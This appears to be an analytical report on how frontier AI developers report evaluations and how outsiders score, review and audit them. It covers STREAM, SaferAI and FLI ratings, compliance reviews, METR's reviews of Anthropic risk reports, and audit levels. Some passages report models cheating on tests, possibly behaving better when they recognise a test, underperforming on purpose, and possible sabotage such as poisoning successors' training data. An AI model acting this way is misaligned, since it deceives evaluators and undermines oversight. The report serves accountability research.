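STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test as long as readers could see the flaws. It would also be hard to catch a developer that reported false results in the right format. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

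### Three system cards from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available at the time. Some STREAM criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automatic grading, which leaves 23 to compare.

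Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one of the three developers, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. Results for any single test were worse. On their best-reported tests, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria and Google 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Each company could therefore have improved its system card a good deal by copying the others.

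Details missing from a published document can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, had both models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden a real improvement. OpenAI was not ignoring SecureBio's recommended format, which was published only after OpenAI's system card came out.

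Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test. Even so, a reader who had seen only Google's comparison, with its modest gain over older models, might have been surprised that Gemini scored at about expert level. Scoring at that level on a written test doesn't put a model above Google's threshold, but it makes the test much harder to use as evidence that the model is below it.

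Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and published no sample, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Publishing a partly redacted question would have allowed readers to see which skill was being tested.

No developer gave a sample question, a full account of its elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion. The last omission seems the most serious, because a developer that never states what would change its mind can reconcile almost any result with the decision it wanted. Anthropic published pass marks for individual tests, but did not say what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative list of such results in advance, without binding themselves to it. Developers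 could still use their judgement, but they would have to explain any departure from the list.

The scores cover three old system cards and depend on the judgement of three people who also helped write the standard. These three people sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### Results with and without safeguards

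A model can do badly on a dangerous-capability test because it lacks the ability or because it refuses to answer. To show that the model is below a capability threshold, the developer therefore needs to test a version without the safeguards that make it refuse. If the developer claims that safeguards make the model safe to release despite its ability, it also needs to test the model with them in place.

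In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish test results for their models both with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards show how much harm could follow if attackers jailbroke the model or stole its weights, while the others show whether the protections work. At the time, OpenAI had published both for o1, Anthropic had reported mainly on versions of Claude that rarely refused requests, and Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model.

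The researchers demonstrated the argument on four models, all long superseded. They estimated the models' ability with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry score | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
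| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Someone who saw only the chemistry scores would have thought GPT-4o and o1 equally worrying. Judged only by compliance rates, o1 looked as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it would have been much more dangerous if its safeguards had failed. The test was a demonstration, and Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards.

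Removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, perhaps because training it not to refuse had damaged its performance. A cautious developer should publish both scores and base its threshold decision on the higher one.

### Anthropic's risk reports and safety roadmap

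A system card usually describes one model at the time of its release. Some risks depend on several models, or on safeguards that the company changes months later. Anthropic's risk reports are meant to cover these risks by periodically assessing all its models together with the safeguards in place. If a report covers every model, it should also include any strong model that only the company's staff use.

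Readers of any overall assessment may not be able to tell which judgements its conclusion depends on. A developer could help by listing the claims its conclusion needs, the evidence for each, and how the conclusion would change if that claim were false.

Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on the dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. But it chooses the goals, decides whether it has met them and can replace them. Its grades would be more persuasive if it wrote down in advance what would count as success and kept the goals it missed on the page beside those it met. Outsiders can't tell from the grades alone whether a company that meets every goal it sets for itself is doing excellent work or setting easy goals.

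### A one-page threshold decision record

A system card can run to hundreds of pages and still leave out who made the threshold decision or when. A short record of each decision would help. The one below takes most of its fields from STREAM and adds fields on the safety buffer and sign-off, which reflect how developers make threshold decisions. The example entries use the invented model from earlier, which completed 45% of a set of tasks against a threshold of 60%.

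| Field | What the developer records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version tested, and how it differs from the one in use | 3 March version, tested with and without safeguards; customers get it with them |
| Dates | End of testing, decision, first internal use, public release | 10, 12 and 14 March; 2 April |
| Threshold | The full wording and the version of the framework | "Completes 60% of the expert planning tasks", version 2 |
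| Tests | Scores, uncertainty, and pass marks fixed beforehand | 45% of 100 tasks, standard error 5 points; action due at 42%, a mark set on 1 February |
| Elicitation | Tools, attempts and staff time | Web search, best of five attempts, 300 hours |
| Margin | Allowances for better elicitation and later progress | 10 points and 8 points, for a total of 63% |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and why | Two of nine assessors would have allowed 5 points for elicitation |
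| Sign-off | The decision, who made it, and whether they followed advice | Cannot rule out the threshold; chief executive accepted the safety team's advice |
| Redactions | What kind of detail is missing, why, and who outside has seen it | Task wording, because it could help attackers; a government institute has read it and confirmed the scores |

The model would have been below the threshold under the two dissenting assessors' lower allowance. A reader can see this from the record and ask what evidence supported each figure.

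A developer that had decided carefully would already have all this information. The record would be most useful if developers published one for every new model, including those they judged far below a threshold. Outsiders could then check whether a developer's margins had shrunk over time or whether its chief executive had started to overrule the safety team.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

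Few people will read a dozen frameworks and hundreds of pages of test results. Scorecards give everyone else a comparison, but the people who make them have to decide what to count and how much each item matters.

The most detailed scorecard for written promises is a study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. It scores the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

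For each criterion, a developer gets one of seven scores from 0% to 100%. Vague wording such as "we may consider" earns less than a firm promise. The criteria belong to four groups, and within each group the more important ones have larger weights. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model and 25% for internal audit. If these were the only two criteria in a group and the procedure had three times the weight of audit (both invented assumptions), the group score would be:

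(3 × 75 + 1 × 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5%

The four groups count equally towards the total. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for reducing them and 49% for governance:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25%, or 34% after rounding

The ranking depends heavily on counting the groups equally. If governance were left out, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%. Meta, which finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, would fall behind it if reducing risks counted double. Differences of a point or two therefore don't deserve much attention.

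A low score also doesn't prove that a developer is reckless, because SaferAI deliberately set a standard that no AI developer yet meets. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A developer that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company has already made each of those promises, so the others can't easily argue that they are impossible to make. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and such companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because their models are less likely to trigger them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of one of them, G42, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this and includes the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether SaferAI scored G42 generously.

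### Commitments that weakened without explanation

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, and both made some promises weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. In February 2025, xAI promised to let outside specialists test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. By August, xAI had dropped the promise of outside testing and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities.

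Google DeepMind's older framework named three internal councils involved in its decisions, while the newer one refers to an "appropriate governance function". Google also replaced its example of dangerously fast AI research, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, with a "substantially accelerating" rate. A new provision allows Google to justify releasing a model partly by how little risk the model adds beyond what competitors have already created.

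Another change at xAI is more troubling. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded on cybersecurity tests. The final version in August dropped these thresholds. The company may have had a good reason, such as learning that the tests were poor measures of danger, but it needed to explain the change, because removing a threshold after a model has crossed it looks like an attempt to avoid the consequences.

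A company can change a public document without changing its practices, and it might simplify its framework while improving its internal procedures. A log of changes, with reasons, would more often let outsiders tell whether practices had changed too. Anthropic gave its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause.

### The AI Safety Index and the White House commitments

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than written frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, including those from AI. The July edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. The institute gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew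 best, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic received a C+, with 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, and Meta received a D+ (1.32). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential. Flexible weighting lets the experts use their judgement, but outsiders cannot recalculate the scores as they can with SaferAI's.

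Letter grades can also make small changes look large. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, although its score had dropped only 0.03 points since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss, but the company had stopped answering the survey, so missing information may explain part of it.

The area grades are more useful than the total for judging conditional commitments, because the total also covers military contracts and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. But a reader who sees only an area grade can still miss the loss of an important commitment. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, although in that time the company dropped the framework's best-known promise, which was to pause, and the institute urged it to reverse the decision.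 The rest of the framework may have improved enough to justify the higher grade.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues examined how 16 companies followed eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Most of the companies had signed in 2023. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one supported by enough evidence in its own publications up to the end of 2024. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

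The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated images and audio, where they averaged 92%, but many earned full marks because they made no models of that kind. Some of the companies that scored zero on protecting weights largely don't develop models, so a promise that didn't apply to a company lowered its score there but raised it on marking.

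Two people scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480 (76%), and the whole team then settled the rest. About half the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as the companies' commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", for which only Google and Inflection got the point.

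| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they judged | Written frameworks | Safety practices in general | Evidence of keeping earlier promises |
| Companies | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Criteria | 65, with fixed weights | 37, weighted by each expert | 30, yes or no |
| Evidence | Frameworks only | Public sources and a survey | Companies' own publications |
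| OpenAI | 33%, second | 2.28, second | 83%, first |
| Google | 20%, fifth | 2.01, third | 77%, third |
| Meta | 21%, fourth | 1.32, fourth | 67%, joint fifth |

OpenAI scored 33% because its framework falls far short of what SaferAI would expect of a high-risk industry, and 83% on a separate measure because it had published evidence for most of what it promised the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three rankings, but the rankings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, and all three rankings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

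### What a score leaves out

A company can earn points for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI tied for SaferAI's highest score on promises to disclose risk assessments, at 75%, yet it had released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. SaferAI's study was meant to score promises as written, and the score would have misled anyone who used it to predict what xAI would publish.

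A company can also lose points for good work it keeps private. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they couldn't find enough public evidence, although the companies had promised to publish such evidence for only one of the eight commitments. This matters most for the security of model weights, where companies have good reasons for secrecy. That security is one of the most important protections, because anyone who steals the weights can remove many of the model's other safeguards. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless left investment in it out of its Index because companies so rarely disclose it.

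Scorecards also measure quality poorly. A developer can score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. A score also applies to only one version of a policy. SaferAI gave Anthropic's May 2025 framework 34%, and the company replaced that framework nine months later.

These errors don't cancel out. If two developers have equally good practices but one publishes twice as much, that one will probably score higher on all three scorecards. An outsider should look for evidence that a high-scoring company does what it has written, and consider what a low-scoring company hasn't published.

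### Does public comparison make developers publish more?

Supporters of scorecards can reply that rewarding disclosure is useful. If companies lose points for silence, those with good practices have a reason to describe them, and outsiders can then check the descriptions. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, but acknowledge that ratings could also encourage companies to make promises mainly for show.

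The closest precedent in the technology industry is an index of how well companies respect their users' rights, run by the group Ranking Digital Rights since 2015. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, who drew on internal documents and interviews with people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. This supports the idea that ratings create pressure but doesn't show how much companies changed as a result.

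The AI Safety Index creates some of the same pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with the July edition's finding that leading companies had weakened their commitments. But the scores show little sign of improvement. Eight companies appeared in both of the last two editions, and seven of them scored lower in July. Their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39, though two new indicators and a new panel member could explain some of the fall. In information sharing, where pressure to publish should have the most effect, only Google DeepMind and Meta improved, and the other six got lower grades. For the first time since the index's first edition, the institute received no survey response from xAI.

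Meta is the best example for supporters of grading, because its total score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and it published a fuller safety framework. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also updated theirs. But deadlines to comply with new US and European laws were approaching, and the companies might have made the same changes even if nobody had been grading them.

A better test would apply STREAM to the same three companies' current system cards. If the cards now include sample questions, full elicitation details and the results that would have changed a decision, that would be fairly good evidence that public criticism works, especially for details that no law requires.

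## Third-party reviews of compliance and of developers' risk reports

A scorecard can't account for good work that a developer keeps private, or for promises it breaks inside the company. Someone with access to the company's records could find both. In a compliance review, an outside reviewer checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Outsiders can also review a developer's risk report to judge whether the evidence supports the report's conclusion about how dangerous the developer's models are.

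### Designing a compliance review

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no practical guidance on how to run a compliance review, so they provided some in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Their guidance covers six questions: who does the review, what they see, how they assess compliance, what the company publishes, what happens after a failure, and when reviews take place.

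One paper on compliance reviews rates the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly for reputation, handling of secrets and experience with such reviews, but low for knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review when the paper was written. A developer could therefore hire an accounting firm that subcontracts to an evaluation organisation. At least one of the people who wrote the paper works at METR.

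A reviewer can draw evidence from four levels of the company. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports and approval emails. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work. Technical evidence comes from test results, system logs and the models themselves. A reviewer who sees only structural evidence can confirm that the company has a safety officer, but not that the officer influences decisions.

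To assess compliance, the reviewer can grade each promise as written or first break it down into controls, which are specific actions or records that someone can check. A developer could also commit in advance to delay certain actions, such as releasing a model, if the reviewer finds failures in key areas. If the developer chooses the review date, it can wait until its records look good. Staff may also behave better when they know a review is coming, which Homewood and colleagues point out could be useful during a major release, when careful work matters most.

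They suggest three versions, which a company can mix:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four levels |
| Assessment | Promises as written | Controls for the main promises | Detailed controls |
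| Published | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report |
| Shared privately with governments, customers and industry bodies | Nothing | Summary report | Detailed results |
| After a failure | No delay | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until more key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

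Outsiders would learn very little from the minimalist version. A developer could fail it, announce only that a review had taken place, and carry on as before. It might still help the company's board, and it would be a cheap way to learn how reviews work. Of the first two versions, only the more ambitious would give the public a result. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either in their first review.

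### Turning a promise into a control

Suppose a developer promises to evaluate "every covered model at least every six months". A reviewer can't grade this promise without knowing which models it covers, what counts as an evaluation and when the six months begin. A hypothetical control for this promise would specify all three before the review.

| Part of the control | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitions | "Covered" means any model above a set amount of training compute that staff or customers can use. "Evaluate" means finish every test in the current plan. "Six months" means at most 183 days from the end of one round to the end of the next |
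| Required records | A list of models, time-stamped test logs, signed results, and a note of any delay written when it happened |
| Sample | The dates of all 20 rounds due that year, and the full logs of eight rounds that the reviewer picks at random |
| Pass rule | Compliant if every round was on time and every sampled log is complete. Partly compliant if the only fault is one round up to 14 days late, with a note. Otherwise noncompliant |
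| Finding | Partly compliant: 19 rounds on time and one nine days late, with a note. All eight logs complete |

If the logs for two of the 20 rounds were incomplete, a reviewer who read a random sample of eight would miss both about 35% of the time. With a random sample of 14, the chance of missing both would fall to about 8%. With so few rounds, the reviewer might as well read all the logs if the developer will pay for the time.

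Any sample drawn from the developer's list would miss a model that isn't on it. To find such a model, the reviewer would have to compare the list with records of what is running on the company's computers. Those records are technical evidence, which only the comprehensive version includes.

A fixed pass rule also prevents later arguments about whether a lapse counts. When Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late in 2024, it decided for itself how serious the delay was. Under the rule above, the result would have depended on whether someone had recorded the delay at the time.

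Suppose the developer promises "appropriate safeguards" before release. The reviewer can ask for a list of safeguards and sample every release, but can't define what counts as passing, because the promise doesn't specify which attackers the safeguards should stop or how often. One reviewer might accept a filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests while another demands 99.9%, and both readings would fit the promise. The developer could require an executive to sign a statement that the safeguards are appropriate. A reviewer could easily check for the signature, but it wouldn't show that the statement is true.

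Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers report when they can't determine compliance and list the promises that need clearer definitions. They also want developers to replace optional wording with conditions. Their example is Anthropic's 2025 policy, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input", a promise it could not have breached whether or not it consulted experts.

Even good controls mostly measure activity rather than results. In one of the paper's examples, a company wants to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. Staff could do all of this and still fail to notice that the safety case was no longer accurate.

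### What reviewers can check before a threshold

Many of a developer's duties don't depend on a model reaching a threshold. A reviewer can check the testing schedule with a control like the one above. To check elicitation, the reviewer can compare the tools, attempts and staff hours in the test logs with those in the test plan. A company that skipped repeated attempts, as Anthropic did in some of its 2024 evaluations, would have to explain why.

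Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to update its board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance. A reviewer could quickly confirm both from access lists and board papers. It would take longer to find out whether the employees felt free to object to what they read.

Readiness is harder to grade as yes or no. Homewood and colleagues give a five-level scale for judging how well developed a company's process is when it has promised to forecast when its models will reach thresholds. At the first level, the company does little or no forecasting. At the third, which is often the target for such processes, it forecasts consistently and uses the results in decisions about preparedness. At the fifth, its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of the best forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate the accuracy scores. Reviewers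 can also test readiness by running an incident drill on the company's live systems.

No review can establish in advance that a developer will hold back a profitable model. A reviewer can check that the company has a procedure for pausing and that a named person can order a pause, but can't examine records of a decision nobody has had to make yet. The reviewer also can't test safeguards that don't exist yet. A compliance review would not reveal that a threshold decision was wrong if the developer had followed every step of the procedure.

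### Review promises without public results

Anthropic promises to commission a third-party compliance review roughly once a year. The review covers the main procedural commitments in the company's policy and focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". According to Homewood and colleagues, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has also committed to a compliance review.

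Neither company appears to have published a result. Anthropic had made its commitment by 2025, so it should have completed at least one review by now if it kept to its schedule. But it promises only to commission the review, and its policy doesn't specify who should conduct it, what they may see, whether the public will learn the result, or what the company will do if it fails the review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a review was good, or whether it happened at all. Anthropic could fix much of this by publishing the reviewer's name, the dates covered and the overall result each year.

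### Anthropic's rules for reviewing its risk reports

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy has much more detailed rules for outside review of its risk reports. Within a week of sending a report to its board, Anthropic gives the reviewer the full report, apart from anything it must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer judges whether the report has enough information, sound reasoning and reasonable redactions, and recommends ways to reduce the risks. Apart from confidential information, the reviewer can publish anything, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

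Anthropic requires reviewers to know how dangerous-capability tests can give misleading results. Their organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers themselves can't be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone who works there. Anthropic also rules out organisations whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with it and similar companies.

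In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the company's board, the power to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust can also request a review of any risk report. This is an important check because a company that chooses its own reviewers could choose lenient ones.

But the policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic has not announced a model that has crossed this threshold. Outside review is therefore another conditional commitment, and it depends on one of the thresholds Anthropic finds hardest to judge.

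Until then, Anthropic or the Trust decides whether there is a review. The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that in the Trust's position he would request one next time at the latest.

The rules also set no consequence for a bad review. Anthropic wants reviewers' judgements to carry "significant weight" with the public and its staff, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if Anthropic's case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

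### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has sought reviews that its policy didn't require. In October 2025, METR reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and it reviewed two more of the company's reports in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extends this kind of work to four developers. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR judged whether the company's arguments supported its conclusions, not whether it had followed its policy, which is closer to a review of adequacy than of compliance.

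For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the full report and a draft of the internal critique, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had considered eight ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as the model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR agreed that five of them added little risk and mostly agreed about the other three.

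METR had two major disagreements with Anthropic. The more important was over whether Anthropic's tests would have detected harmful goals, since a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tests, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR thought it might have missed something worse. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals. The second disagreement was that METR found too little evidence on the limits of what the model could do by itself, since Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff.

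Some of METR's more favourable judgements rested on what Anthropic told it privately. Anthropic told METR that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them, but that staff had done a basic check of those environments and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then treated the issue as minor. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at covert sabotage than reported. This slightly reduced METR's worry about that ability, but made METR expect more undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

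METR's draft review led Anthropic to improve its report, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor criticisms from a second version of the review. METR (2026) published both versions on 12 March, so readers can see what changed.

METR was more critical of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. In its summary, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of very low risk if it had to rely only on Anthropic's evidence. Besides the problems with the staff survey already described, METR criticised the survey's wording. Asking about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months could have encouraged staff to underrate the model. METR's own experiments with programmers also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their productivity.

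Anthropic argued that automated AI research would give early warning of dangerous automation in other fields. METR thought this was likely but didn't investigate the claim deeply, because it lacked the biology and cybersecurity expertise to do so. METR also did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, or assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence out of the public report.

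In both reviews, METR became more confident because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident. A reviewer judging a model before release, or a model that only the company's staff use, would not have that evidence and would depend much more on evidence from the developer. Reviews can also arrive too late. The review on automated research took 63 days from start to publication and did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

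Anthropic let METR announce that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if Anthropic had used its veto. METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future. Anthropic's policy already describes that arrangement.

Anthropic also tried an internal reviewer with wider access than METR had. According to The Next Web, Anthropic let its model Claude Mythos 5 search internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft August report misrepresented what the company knew. The model's review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A company's own model cannot replace an independent reviewer, but the criticisms suggest what an outsider could find with the same access.

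### Objections to outside review

Reviewers can leak secrets or give attackers another way in. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They answer that developers can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, logging every file the reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Banks and cloud companies already let outsiders inspect their security, and these reviews can also find weaknesses. METR's work shows that a reviewer can find important faults from documents and written answers alone.

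Reviews take money and staff time, and some of this burden is the same for companies of any size, so it would be hardest on small developers. Homewood and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller review, appointing one person to deal with the reviewer, and doing an internal review first to fix the obvious problems. These suggestions are reasonable, although outsiders would learn more if the company also published the findings of its internal review.

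A favourable review can create false confidence, especially if the reviewer wants to be hired again. Homewood and colleagues reply that reviewers also have reputations to protect, and that a developer can use several reviewers. They advise against choosing a reviewer that also sells model evaluations to the developer. This advice makes it harder to follow their suggestion of pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation organisation, because the evaluation organisations that know a developer's models best may already work for it.

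A reviewer can also miss a problem because nobody thought to look for it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors tested and rated its models. Anthropic overlooked these platforms in its February risk report. It later found no clearly concerning misuse, but in August it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". A reviewer who sampled the filters' logs would have seen nothing wrong, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. To find the gap, the reviewer would have had to list every way to access the models and check that the filters worked on each.

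Employees may withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Some may also own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection and clear rules on what staff may share. Such rules look especially important after OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance, but these could give staff a reason to hide lapses.

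Full compliance with a weak framework proves little, and Homewood and colleagues leave the question of whether a framework is adequate to separate reviews. Compliance reviews could also weaken frameworks, because a developer that expects to be graded on every specific promise has a reason to make fewer specific promises. A reviewer could discourage this by publishing how many promises were too vague to grade and whether that number had risen since the last review.

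## Testing and audits with inside access

METR judged Anthropic's risk reports mostly from documents and written answers. Outsiders can also get deeper access to a developer, either to test its models or to audit the company. People sometimes confuse these two kinds of assessment.

A test shows what one model did under certain conditions. An audit checks whether an organisation's statements are true and whether its practices meet a standard. If a tester spends three weeks trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon and it never gives useful help, that is good evidence about that model. But an auditor would have to find out whether the company has a stronger model that only its staff use, whether thieves could copy its model weights, and whether its managers had planned to release the model whatever the result.

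*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outsiders get deep access to private information about a company's models, computing hardware and governance. Auditors who look at only one of these can make what the paper calls an abstraction error, judging the whole from a part. For example, if a company protected its public service well but stored its model weights carelessly, an audit of the service alone would miss the weakness.

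Most outside work so far is testing, and there isn't much of it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them internally. METR corrected the impression that it was an auditor, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that tests can serve as part of an audit only if they are technically rigorous and the company uses them in its decisions.

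### Four levels of assurance

Because audits can differ greatly in how much they prove, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's findings. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are true |
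| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, computing records, decision records, and staff from several departments | The samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, the training data, and any process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
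| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and surprise inspections | Nobody is cheating in a way that the designers of the checks have never thought of |

Suppose a developer claims that "no model, including internal ones, has reached the threshold". This is true only if none of the models the auditors know about has the dangerous ability, and no model they don't know about has it either.

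At AAL-1, auditors could switch off the filters on the system the company sells, test it, and report that they found no sign of the high-risk capability. They would rely almost entirely on what the company told them about its internal models. They could conclude that one system showed no sign of reaching the threshold in three weeks of testing, but the audit would add little support to the company's claim that it has nothing more dangerous.

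At AAL-2, auditors would rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They could repeat some of the company's tests, look for signs that a model was underperforming on purpose, and check that the model they tested was the one in use. They could also read the records of the threshold decision and interview the people who made it. This should catch a company that published only its most reassuring results.

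An AAL-2 audit could still miss a secret model. Suppose a company used 100 units of computing power in a year, its records account for 92 of them, and training a leading model takes five (all invented figures). The missing eight units could reflect careless bookkeeping, or they could include an undisclosed training run. The auditors would have good reason to ask, but they could not settle the matter from records the company had supplied. A company that wanted to deceive them could also record the run as something else.

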